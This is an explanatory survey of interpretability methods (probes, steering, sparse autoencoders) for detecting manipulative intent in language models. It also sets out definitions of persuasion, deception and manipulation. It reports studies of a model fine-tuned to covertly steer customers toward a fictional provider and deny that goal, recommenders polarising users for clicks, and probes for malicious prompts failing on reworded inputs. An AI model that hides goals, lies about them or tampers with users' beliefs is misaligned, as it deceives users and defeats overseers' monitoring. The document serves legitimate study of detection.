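# Probing language models for manipulative intent and for their models of the user

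## How researchers read and change a model's internal states

A language model is a computer program that writes text one small piece at a time. Between receiving a user's words and producing its own, it computes a very large number of intermediate values. Interpretability researchers record these values, train small classifiers to recover information from them, and alter them to see whether the model's output changes. This work is relevant to manipulation because a message that changes someone's mind may read the same whether or not the system selected its words for that effect.

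The same difficulty arises in a simpler form when a model denies having a hidden goal. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) compared two copies of one language model that had each been fine-tuned, or trained further. They had trained one copy to steer business customers who ask about graphics chips towards renting from Bird Labs, a fictional cloud provider, and to deny doing so. The other copy had no such goal. Both copies deny the goal when a user asks about it, so a monitor that sees only the conversation cannot tell which denial is false. A detector that worked on the copies' internal numbers told the two kinds of denial apart almost every time. Researchers call a model that they have deliberately given a known trait or hidden goal a *model organism*. Such models are useful because researchers know the right answer before they test the detector.

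### From text to activations

Mint's *The search for consciousness inside LLMs* outlines how a model produces a reply. Software splits the user's words into tokens, each a word or part of a word, and converts the tokens to numbers. The numbers pass through a stack of layers, and the last layer yields the next token. The model adds that token to the input and repeats the process until the reply is complete.

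What happens in the stack matters here. Each token enters it as a list of numbers of fixed length, typically several thousand in a large model. A layer takes the list for each token, computes a second list of the same length, and adds it to what was there. The next layer does the same to the sum:

list after layer i = list after layer i − 1 + what layer i contributes

This running sum is called the *residual stream*. Because each layer adds to it rather than replacing it, information from an early layer can still be available to a much later one. Layers also move information between tokens, but only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the list at the last token of a conversation can hold information about everything before it.

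Below, an *activation* means the list of numbers at one layer and one token. Training fixes a model's weights, which stay the same in every conversation, but the model computes new activations for every input. The model in the Bird Labs case has 64 layers, so a 500-token conversation produces 32,000 activations, each a long list.

Anyone who can run the model on their own machines can save all of this exactly. David Bau, who studies the internals of neural networks at Northeastern University, says in Persuasion's *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks* that a neuroscientist may need five years to look at a handful of neurons, while a computer scientist can look at billions of signals within minutes. The hard part is making sense of the signals. Bau reduces this problem to working out what a network knows and what it uses. The next method addresses only what the network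 knows, so a positive result doesn't show whether the network uses that knowledge.

### The linear probe

A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts a label, such as "lie" or "honest", from an activation. To build one, a researcher collects examples of both kinds, runs the model on each, saves the activation at a chosen layer and token, and fits the classifier to the saved activations. This does not change the model. If the probe does well on examples that weren't used to fit it, the label is *decodable* from the activations.

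The *linear probe* is the simplest version in wide use:

score = w·h + b

Here h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number. Multiplying each number in h by its counterpart in w and adding up the results gives w·h. The probe assigns the label if the score is above zero. Geometrically, an activation with two numbers is a point on a sheet of paper, one with 4,000 numbers is a point in a space of 4,000 dimensions, and w is a direction in that space. The score measures how far along that direction the point lies.

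One way to find w is to average the model's activations. The essay *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* imagines a model with only three neurons. A researcher has it process cats in various contexts, averages the activations, and gets something like [0.8, 0, 0.35]. The line from zero to that point is a candidate for the cat direction. In practice, researchers usually subtract a second average, taken over examples without cats, to cancel whatever the two sets have in common, such as being English prose. The result is called the *difference of means*. To complete the probe, they set b so that the score is zero halfway between the two averages.

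*Logistic regression* searches for w and b instead. It turns the score into a probability, 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), so a score of zero means 50%. The penalty for each training example is the negative logarithm of the probability that the probe gave to the correct label. This penalty is about 0.1 when that probability is 90%, and about 2.3 when it is 10%, meaning the probe was confident in the wrong label. Gradient descent adjusts w and b in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the average penalty.

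Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025), in *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, give the general form for any number of labels as softmax(Wh + b). W has one row of weights per label, and softmax converts the resulting scores into probabilities that sum to one. With two labels, this reduces to ordinary logistic regression. They needed only about 100 examples per label, and they read from a layer near the end of the model because detection of persuasion worked best there.

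### A worked example

Suppose each activation had only two numbers. A researcher has two positive examples, (2, 1) and (3, 1), and two negative ones, (0, 1) and (1, 1). The positive average is (2.5, 1) and the negative average is (0.5, 1), so the difference of means is w = (2, 0). The point halfway between the averages is (1.5, 1), where w·h = 2 × 1.5 + 0 × 1 = 3. The probe flags any activation whose w·h exceeds 3, which is the same as setting b = −3.

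Now a new activation arrives, (1.8, 5). Its w·h is 2 × 1.8 + 0 × 5 = 3.6, and the probe flags it.

That verdict deserves some suspicion. Every training example had a 1 in second place, and the new activation has a 5. The probe gives the second number no weight, so it cannot register that the case is unlike anything in its training set. Nor do the four examples show that zero was the right weight. Take a rival probe with w = (2, −1) and b = −2:

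| Activation | Label | Score with w = (2, 0), b = −3 | Score with w = (2, −1), b = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | negative | −3 | −3 |
| (1, 1) | negative | −1 | −1 |
| (2, 1) | positive | +1 | +1 |
| (3, 1) | positive | +3 | +3 |
| (1.8, 5) | unknown | +0.6 | −3.4 |

The two probes give identical outputs on every training example but different outputs on the new one. Real activations have thousands of numbers and a researcher may have only a few hundred examples, so there is far more room for this kind of ambiguity than in the toy example. Perfect accuracy on examples that resemble the training set does not resolve the ambiguity, but a test on different kinds of examples can.

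### Steering

Researchers can also write to the residual stream. *Steering* adds a chosen direction to the activation while the model is running:

h′ = h + αv

The direction v often comes from a probe or a difference of means, and the number α sets how far to move h along v and in which direction. The model then runs its remaining layers on h′ instead of h. Researchers usually repeat the addition at many tokens and compare the resulting text with what the model writes without it.

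If v = (2, 0) in the example, setting α = −0.5 changes the flagged activation from (1.8, 5) to (0.8, 5). Its w·h drops from 3.6 to 1.6, so the probe no longer flags it. Setting α = +1 instead changes the activation to (3.8, 5) and raises w·h to 7.6. Setting α = −0.15 would bring it exactly to the threshold. The second number stays at 5 in each case because v's second number is 0.

Adding a multiple of the probe's own direction to an activation always changes the probe's score, even if no later layer uses that direction. To learn whether the change affects behaviour, researchers have to look at what the model then writes. If the direction came from lies and honest answers, and adding it turns honest answers into lies, that is evidence that the direction affects behaviour. But a large enough α produces an activation that no ordinary text would produce, and a change in output there may be poor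 evidence of how the model normally works.

### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and difference-of-means directions require someone to decide in advance what to look for and to label examples of it. A *sparse autoencoder* does not need labels. It is based on the observation that single neurons tend not to correspond to single concepts. *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives an example in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean cat, 1 and 3 chair, and 2 and 3 bread. Such combinations let a network represent many more concepts than it has neurons, but they also make the raw activations very hard to interpret.

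The autoencoder is a separate network that represents each activation with a few active entries from a very long list. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, describe the steps. An encoder maps the activation, a list of d numbers, to a much longer list of m numbers. A selection rule keeps the k largest of these and sets the rest to zero, though some autoencoders enforce sparseness in other ways. A decoder then rebuilds an activation from the numbers that remain. Researchers train the autoencoder to match the original activation closely while using few active entries.

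Each of the m entries is a *feature*, and each has its own direction in activation space, which the decoder adds in proportion to the feature's strength. Suppose an autoencoder for the two-number example has four features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 3) and (−1, 1), and keeps only the strongest. It could rewrite (1.8, 5) as 1.68 × (1, 3), which equals (1.68, 5.04). A single feature is simpler to think about than a pair of numbers, but the result is off by (0.12, −0.04). Real autoencoders leave errors too. To see how much the error matters, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal feed the rebuilt activation into the rest of the model and measure how much the model's prediction loss changes.

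Features don't come with names, so a researcher typically collects the passages on which a feature is most active, looks for what they share, and writes a label such as "flattery" or "legal language". The label is an interpretation that needs testing, for example by steering with the feature's direction as v. There may also be no feature that matches the concept the researcher cares about. In the toy example, the direction that separated positives from negatives was (2, 0), and the one active feature, (1, 3), mixes that direction with something else.

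### Measuring a detector

To turn a probe's scores into decisions, someone has to pick a threshold above which the probe flags a case. *Recall* is the share of true cases, such as lies, that the probe flags. The *false-positive rate* is the share of other cases, such as honest statements, that it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise both figures and never lowers either, so neither means much without the other.

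*AUROC* summarises a detector's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. Suppose two lies score 3.6 and 7 and two honest answers score 2 and 5. The lie scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A threshold of 3 catches both lies but also flags one honest answer, so recall is 100% and the false-positive rate is 50%. Raising the threshold to 6 lowers the false-positive rate to zero and recall to 50%, but doesn't change the AUROC.

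For the Bird Labs denials, Hollinsworth and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.995, with 94% recall at a false-positive rate of 3%. Their detector was a small neural network that reads several layers and many tokens at once, so it is more flexible than a linear probe. Even with an AUROC that high, a 3% false-positive rate would mean 30,000 false alarms a day in a service that gives a million honest answers a day. This is why researchers often fix the false-positive rate first. They score a set of answers known to be honest, set the threshold at, say, the 99th percentile of their scores, and then report recall. The resulting 1% false-positive rate holds for similar answers, but the same threshold may flag a much larger share of honest answers in a different kind of conversation.

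### Text the model wrote and text it only reads

A model computes activations for any text it processes, including text it didn't write. Text that the probed model generated itself is *on-policy*; text from people or other models is *off-policy*. Off-policy text is convenient because researchers can use one labelled collection to probe any number of models. Jaipersaud and colleagues had GPT-4o write conversations between a persuader and a listener, then trained their probes on the activations of a much smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, as it processed them. One of their test sets contains conversations between pairs of people.

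*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) explains why the difference could matter. Activation oracles are models that answer plain-language questions about another model's activations. One way to train an oracle is to have it predict the surrounding text from an activation. The paper argues that when the model being studied didn't write that text, good predictions may require little more than knowing the preceding words. It hypothesizes that the studied model's own output is better training material because it ties the task to what that model is representing.

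Authorship can also distort a probe's results directly. If every lie in a training set were on-policy and every honest answer off-policy, a probe could score perfectly by detecting who wrote the text. Hollinsworth and colleagues guarded against this by adding off-policy examples to the parts of their data where models had produced their own lies. The model may not have written even the assistant's side of a conversation, because a researcher can insert words there, a technique called prefilling, and have the model process them as if it had written them.

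A probe that detects persuasion in a conversation between two people captures something about how the model processes persuasive text. To find out whether the same pattern appears when the model itself is persuading someone, researchers need to test the probe separately on text the model wrote.

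## What it means to aim at changing a user's beliefs

"Trying to change the user's beliefs" is not yet a clear enough label for a probe, because nearly every useful reply changes a belief. When someone asks a chatbot for a train time, the answer gives them a new belief, and nobody would call that manipulation. *Influence* is the broad term for any effect on what a person believes, wants, feels or does. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, point out that almost any AI system in contact with people will influence them, and that many are valuable because they do. The narrower terms depend on the influencer's aim and on how much of that aim the other person can see.

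### Persuasion, deception and manipulation

*Persuasion* is an attempt to change someone's beliefs or choices, and it can be open and honest. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) describes it as arguing openly for a position that the listener can judge on its merits. Carroll and colleagues sort cases by awareness and consent. They call influence persuasion if the person knows about it and meaningfully assents to it, and coercion if the person knows about it but does not assent. Coercion leaves the victim's reasoning intact. A mugger's victim, for example, thinks clearly about whether to hand over the wallet, and does so because the mugger has made every other option worse.

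Persuasion can use more than argument. A smoker may learn nothing new from graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body, but Carroll and colleagues count such pictures among the cases that are not clearly manipulative.

*Deception* has a more settled meaning. A deceiver intends someone to believe something that the deceiver believes is false. The deceiver's words can be true. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a person who doesn't want you to board a plane tells you about real, recent plane crashes. A speaker who says something false by mistake isn't deceiving anyone in this sense.

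Manipulation has no agreed definition. The philosopher Robert Noggle has surveyed the main accounts, and *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) summarises two of them. On the trickery account, a manipulator induces a faulty mental state in someone, which may be a false belief or a misplaced desire or emotion. Critics object that this leaves out charm, peer pressure and emotional blackmail. On the pressure account, a manipulator makes things worse for someone who doesn't do what the manipulator wants, but this leaves out much trickery. Other accounts treat manipulation as influence that bypasses reason.

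Daniel Susser and co-authors, as quoted by Carroll and colleagues, define manipulation as "intentionally and covertly influencing" someone's decision-making by exploiting their vulnerabilities in making decisions. Researchers disagree about whether manipulation must be covert. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) cites guilt trips as a difficulty for tying manipulation too closely to covertness. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) treats covertness as a common feature of manipulation that is neither necessary nor sufficient. Carroll and colleagues think it is probably necessary.

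Some of this disagreement may come from whether the method or the objective is hidden. Carroll and colleagues define covertness as the degree to which a person is unaware of *how* a system is trying to change them. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an *objective* that the user can't see. A man whose mother makes him feel guilty about Christmas knows what she wants, but he may not notice how her remark about the empty chair affects him. Below, manipulation means covert influence that bypasses or undermines a person's own reasoning, where either the method or the objective may be covert.

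### Whether manipulation requires intent

Carroll and colleagues describe definitions of manipulation along four axes: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an *incentive* for a behaviour if the behaviour raises its reward during training. It has *intent* if people can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. Harm is hard to build into a definition because people can disagree about whether a given influence is harmful. For example, changing the default on an organ-donor form raises registrations by exploiting inertia. Some would call that a beneficial manipulation, while others would say that overriding someone's deliberation is itself a harm.

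The field is most divided over whether manipulation requires intent. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) objects that if manipulation requires an intention to trick, and AI systems have no intentions or only opaque ones, then behaviour that looks plainly manipulative won't count. *Alignment of Language Agents* drops the requirement for language models, citing the philosopher Marcia Baron, who argues that even a human manipulator need not be aware of an intent to manipulate. As Carroll and colleagues report her view, it is enough to intend some aim and be reckless about how to reach it. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that one could instead impute intent from an AI system's designers, or replace intent with foreseeable effect, as negligence law does.

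The argument for requiring intent is that definitions without it include accidents. Suppose a system in training tries actions at random, and one happens to be covert, harmful and well rewarded. Carroll and colleagues think a definition that counted this as manipulation would be too lax, since the system does not do it consistently. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* likewise uses intent to separate systems that manipulate incidentally from those that do so purposefully. Carroll and colleagues note that the law on market manipulation requires intent in the United States but not in the United Kingdom.

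Whether a definition of manipulation should require intent depends on what the definition is for. A regulator who wants to protect users can leave intent out, because a user loses the same money either way. A researcher who wants to know what a model encodes has to include it, because intent is what they are investigating. It therefore helps to distinguish *manipulation*, which can be defined without reference to intent, from an *aim to change beliefs*, a state in which a model selects its words because of their expected effect on what the user believes. A model could have this aim without manipulating anyone, for example while teaching algebra.

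### Incentives in causal diagrams

One way to make "incentive" exact is to draw what affects what. A *causal influence diagram* has nodes for the agent's decisions, for other variables in its environment and for its reward, with an arrow wherever one thing directly affects another. An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable X if

decision → … → X → … → reward

is a path in the diagram. In words, the agent's choice can change its reward by way of X.

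*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) draws such a diagram for a news recommender that learns by trial and error to earn clicks. The user's opinions are a node in the diagram, although the system never observes them directly. One path runs from a recommendation to the user's later opinions, then to later clicks, and then to reward. The system therefore has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions. It has an *instrumental goal* if shifting them in some particular direction would also raise its expected reward.

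Kasirzadeh and Evans then separate having a goal available from acting on it:

- User tampering is *learnable* if the system has an instrumental goal to affect the user's opinions at some point in time.
- The system *exploits* user tampering if, in at least one state, it makes a different recommendation from the one it would have learned to make in a world where recommendations had no effect on later opinions.

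The first definition covers the situation, and the second covers what the system learned in it. Kasirzadeh and Evans state that learnability is necessary but not sufficient for tampering. A system may have too little data or training to find the strategy, or it may settle on a different one.

Kasirzadeh and Evans also simulated the problem. Their recommender could show left-wing, centrist or right-wing articles to five artificial users, 30 articles per session. Seeing an article from the opposing side made a user more likely to click on articles from their own side later. With the two left-wing users, the trained system typically began with centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed the user's leanings. It then switched to mostly right-wing articles, which got few clicks at the time but polarised the user, leading to more clicks on left-wing articles later. It tampered with every user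 except the centrist. Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the polarisation rule themselves, so the simulation is evidence that an ordinary learning algorithm can find such a strategy where one exists, but not evidence about what any real platform has learned.

Similarly, developers often train chatbots on human ratings, and a message can change a rating by changing what the rater believes. Carroll and colleagues conclude that such training probably creates an incentive to win approval by any means available, including manipulation. But the incentive is part of the training setup, and two models trained the same way could differ in whether they choose their words for their effect on beliefs.

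### Intention in causal models

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define intention by an agent's reasons for choosing its action. In their first, informal version, an agent took action *a* with the intention of causing outcome *o* if it would have had no need to take *a* had *o* been guaranteed anyway. More precisely, there is some other action *a′* that would have served the agent at least as well as *a* if *a′* had also been guaranteed to bring about *o*.

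Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car, as he foresaw. If the insurer were going to pay him anyway, Bob would leave the garage alone, so he intended to get the money. If something else were going to destroy the car anyway, he would still light the fire, so he did not intend to destroy the car.

The full definition uses *policies*, which are rules for what to do given what the agent observes, and *settings*, which are the ways that chance events can turn out. An agent following policy π intentionally causes a set of outcomes in a setting if those outcomes belong to some set Y, held fixed in certain settings including this one, and some alternative policy π̂ satisfies

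expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π̂ with Y fixed as it would be under π

where no smaller choice of outcomes or settings would do. The left side is what the agent gets from the policy it follows. The right side is what it would get from the alternative if someone supplied the outcomes in Y for free. If the free outcomes make the alternative at least as good, they were the agent's reason for choosing π. Ward and colleagues add the demand for a smallest set to keep side effects out. Someone may give to charity to help people, impress friends and reduce their taxes, and also end up on a mailing list. The first three together might explain the gift, and the mailing list adds nothing.

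They apply this to a recommender that earns 1 when the user watches and 0 otherwise. Half of users prefer comedy and half prefer drama, and any user will watch addictive content. A policy of always showing addictive content earns 1 on average. They compare it with a deliberately bad policy that shows drama to comedy fans and comedy to drama fans, which earns 0. If every user were guaranteed to watch, the bad policy would earn 1 too. The condition becomes 1 ≤ 1, so the recommender intends the user to watch.

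By the same calculation, a policy that shows each user what they like also intends the user to watch, though Ward and colleagues call this policy helpful and the other manipulative. So intending to influence someone is not by itself manipulation. For a language model to intend to change a user's belief, there would have to be a path from its message, through the belief, to whatever the model is pursuing. Ward and colleagues prove that an intended outcome always lies on such a path, which is also the condition for an instrumental control incentive. But not every agent with such a path intends the outcome. The incentive depends on what the best policies could gain by controlling a variable, while intention depends on why the agent chose its policy.

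This definition depends on the agent's own beliefs and utilities, which are hard to inspect. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural version. Write Γ(M) for the policy that a system adopts in situation M. The system behaviourally intends the outcomes in question if, again for a smallest set Y containing them,

Γ(M) ≠ Γ(M with Y fixed as it would be under the original policy)

That is, the system changes what it does once the outcomes are guaranteed. The two versions provably agree if the system acts optimally under every such change and switches policies only when the new one is strictly better.

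They tried the behavioural test on GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. When told to get the user to say "banana", GPT-4 answered a question about breakfast with hints about a long yellow fruit. When the user's question already contained the word "banana", it agreed that a banana was a good choice. When the question contained "apple" instead, it kept hinting at a banana. By the test, GPT-4 intended the user to say "banana" but not "apple".

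A second test is harder to interpret. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Taken at face value, this implies that GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how to make an explosive, but Ward and colleagues offer two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognized that the instructions were for C-4 until the user named it, or the word may have made it give more weight to harmlessness over helpfulness. The added sentence both told GPT-4 that the user already had this knowledge and gave it new cues about the request. Tests that rely on changing the prompt generally have this weakness, which is one reason to want a method that changes a model's estimate of what the user believes without changing the text it reads.

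### Deception in causal models

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, set out a matching definition of deception, taken from earlier work by Ward and co-authors. It needs a behavioural notion of belief first. An agent believes a proposition φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would have acted differently had it observed that φ is false. Then S deceives T about φ if

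1. S intentionally causes T's decision,
2. T has a false belief about φ, and
3. S does not believe φ.

A game illustrates this. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the signaller knows which. It either defends or retreats, and an opponent who sees this decides whether to attack. The signaller earns 2 if it avoids an attack, plus 1 if it defends when strong or retreats when weak. The opponent wants to attack only a weak signaller.

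In equilibrium the signaller always defends, and the opponent attacks only if it sees a retreat. A weak signaller earns 2 by defending, but would earn only 1 by retreating because the opponent would attack. If it were guaranteed not to be attacked, it would earn 3 by retreating, so it defends to avoid the attack. The opponent acts as though the signaller were strong and would have attacked had it known the signaller was weak, so it has a false belief. The signaller doesn't share that belief, so all three conditions hold.

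This definition differs from the everyday one in ways that matter for a detector. The first condition concerns what T does rather than what T believes. The second requires the deception to succeed, so a lie that nobody believes doesn't count, although the liar's intent is the same. The third is satisfied even by a speaker who has no opinion about φ. Below, *deceptive intent* means an aim to make someone believe something the model treats as false. This is narrower than the definition above because having no opinion isn't enough, and broader because the attempt doesn't have to succeed.

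### Levels of deception

Something can mislead without being intended to. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) adapts a scale that Mitchell and Thompson devised for animals.

At the bottom is *passive deception*. A stick insect's body fools predators, but the insect does nothing to bring this about and can't stop.

*Conditioned deception* responds to circumstances, through instinct or learning. For example, a dog whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden once it is let out. The whining gives its owner a false belief, but the dog may only have learned that whining gets it into the garden.

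In *tactical deception*, the deceiver acts in order to affect someone else's mind. A poker player bluffs because she expects her opponent to believe she has a better hand and fold. If she thought her opponent would call, she would play differently.

A dog following a habit and a dog that had worked out its owner's beliefs could whine in exactly the same way, so one visit to the garden can't show which kind of dog it is. Smith and colleagues suggest watching what the dog does when its owner is clearly sceptical. If it keeps whining, it is probably following a habit. Both this test and the one Ward and colleagues use change something about the situation and look for a change in behaviour, but Ward and colleagues guarantee the outcome, while the owner's scepticism makes it less likely.

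Smith and colleagues care about the distinction because tactical and conditioned deception might have little in common inside a model, so a probe fitted to one could miss the other entirely.

### Five parts of the aim

An aim to change beliefs is too large a thing to look for all at once. Suppose a chatbot is recommending a paid storage plan to a user who thinks the free one is enough. A covert, tactical attempt to change the user's mind would involve several parts that researchers could look for separately:

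1. **The user's present belief.** The model encodes that the user thinks the free plan is enough.
2. **The belief aimed at.** It encodes what the user is to believe afterwards, that they need the paid plan.
3. **The expected effect of an utterance.** It encodes a forecast, for instance that a story about lost family photos would worry this user more than a table of prices would.
4. **The choice because of that effect.** It produces the story rather than the table because of that forecast.
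5. **Concealment.** It keeps the objective or the method out of the user's sight, for instance by presenting a sales pitch as neutral advice.

The first three parts are pieces of information, so a probe might in principle recover them from activations. Finding them would not show that the model intends to manipulate anyone. A model reading a transcript of two strangers arguing could encode what each of them thinks, what each wants the other to think and which remark is likely to work, because this information helps it predict the next line.

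The choice is a relation between the forecast and the words, so no classifier that only reads activations can establish it. Establishing it would require altering the forecast and seeing whether the model picks other words. In this case, the test from Ward and colleagues is whether the model would still tell the story about the photos if it estimated that the user already wanted the paid plan.

Concealment helps distinguish manipulation from open persuasion. It also has a weaker form, in which the model merely fails to mention its objective, and a stronger form, in which it chooses words because they keep the user from noticing that objective. In the stronger form, the model has a second aim of influencing the user's beliefs, this time about the model itself.

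A model can aim to change a user's beliefs whether or not it believes what it wants the user to believe, but the intent is deceptive only when the model believes it is false.

### Hard cases

The parts can occur separately in familiar situations. "Not needed" in the table means that the behaviour can occur without that part, so seeing the behaviour is no evidence that the part is present.

| Case | Present belief | Belief aimed at | Expected effect | Choice because of it | Concealment |
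|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher correcting a mistake | yes | yes, a true one | yes | yes | not needed |
| Open advocate | not needed | yes | yes | yes | no |
| True remark meant to mislead | not needed | yes, a false one | yes | yes | yes |
| Calculating flatterer | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Habitual flatterer | not needed | not needed | not needed | not needed | not needed |
| Actor playing a crooked salesman | in the play | in the play | in the play | in the play | in the play |
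| Model trained to answer Alice wrongly | not needed | not needed | not needed | not needed | not needed |

A good teacher has all of the first four parts. She knows what the pupil has got wrong and picks the example most likely to correct it. A detector that flagged every aim to change beliefs would therefore flag good teachers too. Carroll and colleagues mention software that orders maths exercises to improve learning, which would be useless without an incentive to change what students believe. Sahbane and colleagues found the same problem in a small game where one player could earn points only by influencing another player's guess. Removing the path between the players during training prevented deception but left the first player with nothing to learn.

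An open advocate resembles a teacher, except that the belief the advocate promotes may be contestable. An advocate also doesn't need to know what any particular reader thinks. Someone writing a leaflet for a whole town, for example, can still choose words for their effect.

The remark about plane crashes is deceptive because of the conclusion that the listener is supposed to draw. Every sentence in it is true, so checking facts would not expose the deception, and a probe for statements that the speaker treats as false would not detect it either.

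Flattery can be aimed at changing beliefs, but it doesn't have to be. A calculating flatterer tells a novelist that her draft is brilliant because he expects her to believe it and do him a favour. A habitual flatterer has learned that people like praise, and doesn't need to predict what anyone will believe. Smith and colleagues say that behaviour like flattery can broadly count as deceptive, but they leave it out of their target because developers can measure it from outputs and train against it. *Sycophancy*, a shift in a model's answer towards what the user has said they believe, is a poor fit for an aim to change beliefs because it typically leaves the user's opinion unchanged. If sycophancy is aimed at any belief, it may be a belief about the model, such as "it agrees with me".

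The actor playing a crooked salesman tries to fool the customer on stage, but has no wish to fool the audience. Smith and colleagues raise the same worry about models that researchers have instructed to deceive within a fictional scenario. The model may encode all five parts about the fictional listener and none about the real user. A probe that detects an intention to mislead someone, without identifying whom, can't distinguish between the two. However, the fiction doesn't excuse the deception if the user doesn't know about it. When a company instructs a chatbot to play an enthusiastic salesman and a real customer is reading, the conversation's fictional customer is also its real user.

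In the last case, from an experiment that Smith and colleagues cite, researchers trained a model to give wrong answers to any user called Alice. Alice may well end up with false beliefs, but Smith and colleagues think the model is probably executing a trained response rather than trying to get her to believe anything in particular. If so, telling the model that Alice already holds the false belief, or that she never trusts chatbots, should not change its answers. The model might still treat those answers as false, but training could instead have taught it that Alice's presence changes which answer is right.

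### Whether a goal needs an inner representation

Philosophers disagree about whether a model that passed every behavioural test would have a goal. Such a model would adjust to what each user believes, drop the subject once the user agreed and change tactics when the user was sceptical.

Smith and colleagues adopt the *functional* view from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, on which a system has a belief or a goal to the extent that treating it as having one predicts what it does. An explicit inner representation might be sufficient, but it isn't necessary. On the *representational* view, as they describe it, a system must have some internal structure that stands for what it believes. The behavioural definitions from Ward and colleagues fit the functional view.

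Smith and colleagues use a chess example to show that a system can behave in a predictable pattern without representing that pattern. A program that searches through possible moves may often play discovered attacks, where moving one piece opens a line for another, and an opponent could use this pattern to predict its play. Yet the program need not contain anything that stands for "discovered attack", because the search may find each one independently. Smith and colleagues don't think that language models work this way. In a related case, a recommender that Kasirzadeh and Evans trained polarised its users without explicitly modelling their opinions.

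In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue that carrying information about something is not the same as believing it. Tracks in the snow carry information about the local wildlife, but the snow has no beliefs. Even a true representation isn't necessarily a belief, because the standard of correctness for beliefs is truth. A false belief is defective because it is false, whereas there is nothing wrong with imagining that you are a head chef when you aren't. If a model has only learned to predict text, the standard for its states is good prediction. Hofweber and colleagues think that further training that rewards truthfulness may turn some of those states into beliefs.

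They discuss belief rather than goals, but the warning also applies to goals. If a probe recovers "the user needs the paid plan" from a model's activations, the model carries that information. It could be a belief the model aims to give the user, a prediction about the conversation or a summary of what the user just said. On either view, whether it is a goal depends on its role in selecting the model's words.

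The views differ most over negative results. Under the representational view, a thorough enough search that found no representation of a target belief would be strong evidence that the model lacks the goal. It would be much weaker evidence under the functional view, because the goal could exist as a pattern in behaviour without any single internal state that produces it. There is some theoretical reason to expect the behavioural pattern and the representation to occur together. Ward and colleagues cite a result by Richens and Everitt that an agent which acts nearly optimally under many changes to its environment must encode an approximate causal model of that environment. A model that adapted this robustly to users' beliefs would therefore have to encode something about how those beliefs respond. The result does not guarantee that a linear probe could read this information, and Ward and colleagues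 say it is unclear how far language models meet the condition.

The functional view is also hard to apply to language models in practice. Observers can usually infer what an animal believes from what it does, because they have a fair idea of what it wants. With a language model, they are unsure of both the goals and the beliefs, and many combinations of the two would predict the same text. A chatbot that only talks also takes no independent actions that observers could compare with its words. Smith and colleagues suggest that models that use software tools may be easier to study, because their actions can contradict what they have told the user.

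## Whether the model uses what a probe can read

Suppose a probe can tell replies in which a chatbot is trying to change the user's mind from replies in which it isn't, with an AUROC of 0.99. It is tempting to conclude that the model has the aim and that the probe has found it. That conclusion needs four claims, and the AUROC supports only the first:

1. The probe predicts the label on examples that researchers did not use to fit it.
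2. It does so by means of the intent, and not through words or formatting that accompany the intent in this dataset.
3. The same pattern goes with the same intent in other settings.
4. The model uses the pattern when it selects its words.

Most studies that test these claims concern what a *user* intends. They show how reliable the methods are, but not whether models have aims of their own.

### Probes that count words

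The easiest check to run is a *text-only baseline*, such as a bag-of-words classifier, which uses only how often each word appears in an example. If the baseline does as well as the probe, the probe's accuracy on that dataset can't show that it detects anything deeper than vocabulary.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested probes for malicious prompts. The probes scored above 98% on new prompts from the datasets they were fitted to. A classifier that counted words and short phrases scored between 84% and 100%, and usually above 95%. On HarmBench, a collection of malicious prompts not used to fit the probes, the probes caught between 0% and 30.5%. Some of that drop may come from the threshold, because a shift in all the scores can put malicious prompts below it even if the ranking of prompts stays the same. Changes in writing style can also make probes for deception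 fail.

Wang and colleagues tested what the probes had learned by having GPT-4o make malicious prompts harmless while keeping their grammar, so that a request about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these prompts. When GPT-4o rephrased the harmless prompts, the probes correctly left 83% to 100% unflagged. They also flagged 40% to 80% of a set of safe questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process. The probes had evidently learned the phrasing and vocabulary of the malicious prompts in their training data.

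The models did much better than the probes. When asked directly whether the original prompts were harmful, they were right at least 96.5% of the time, so Wang and colleagues attribute the poor results to the probes rather than the models. But a model may work out whether a prompt is harmful mainly when someone asks, which would leave less for a probe to find.

A *control task* tests whether a probe is flexible enough to fit almost any labels. Researchers give the examples arbitrary labels, for instance by shuffling the real ones, and train the same kind of probe on them. If this probe scores nearly as well as the one trained on the real labels, the original score is weak evidence about what the model represents.

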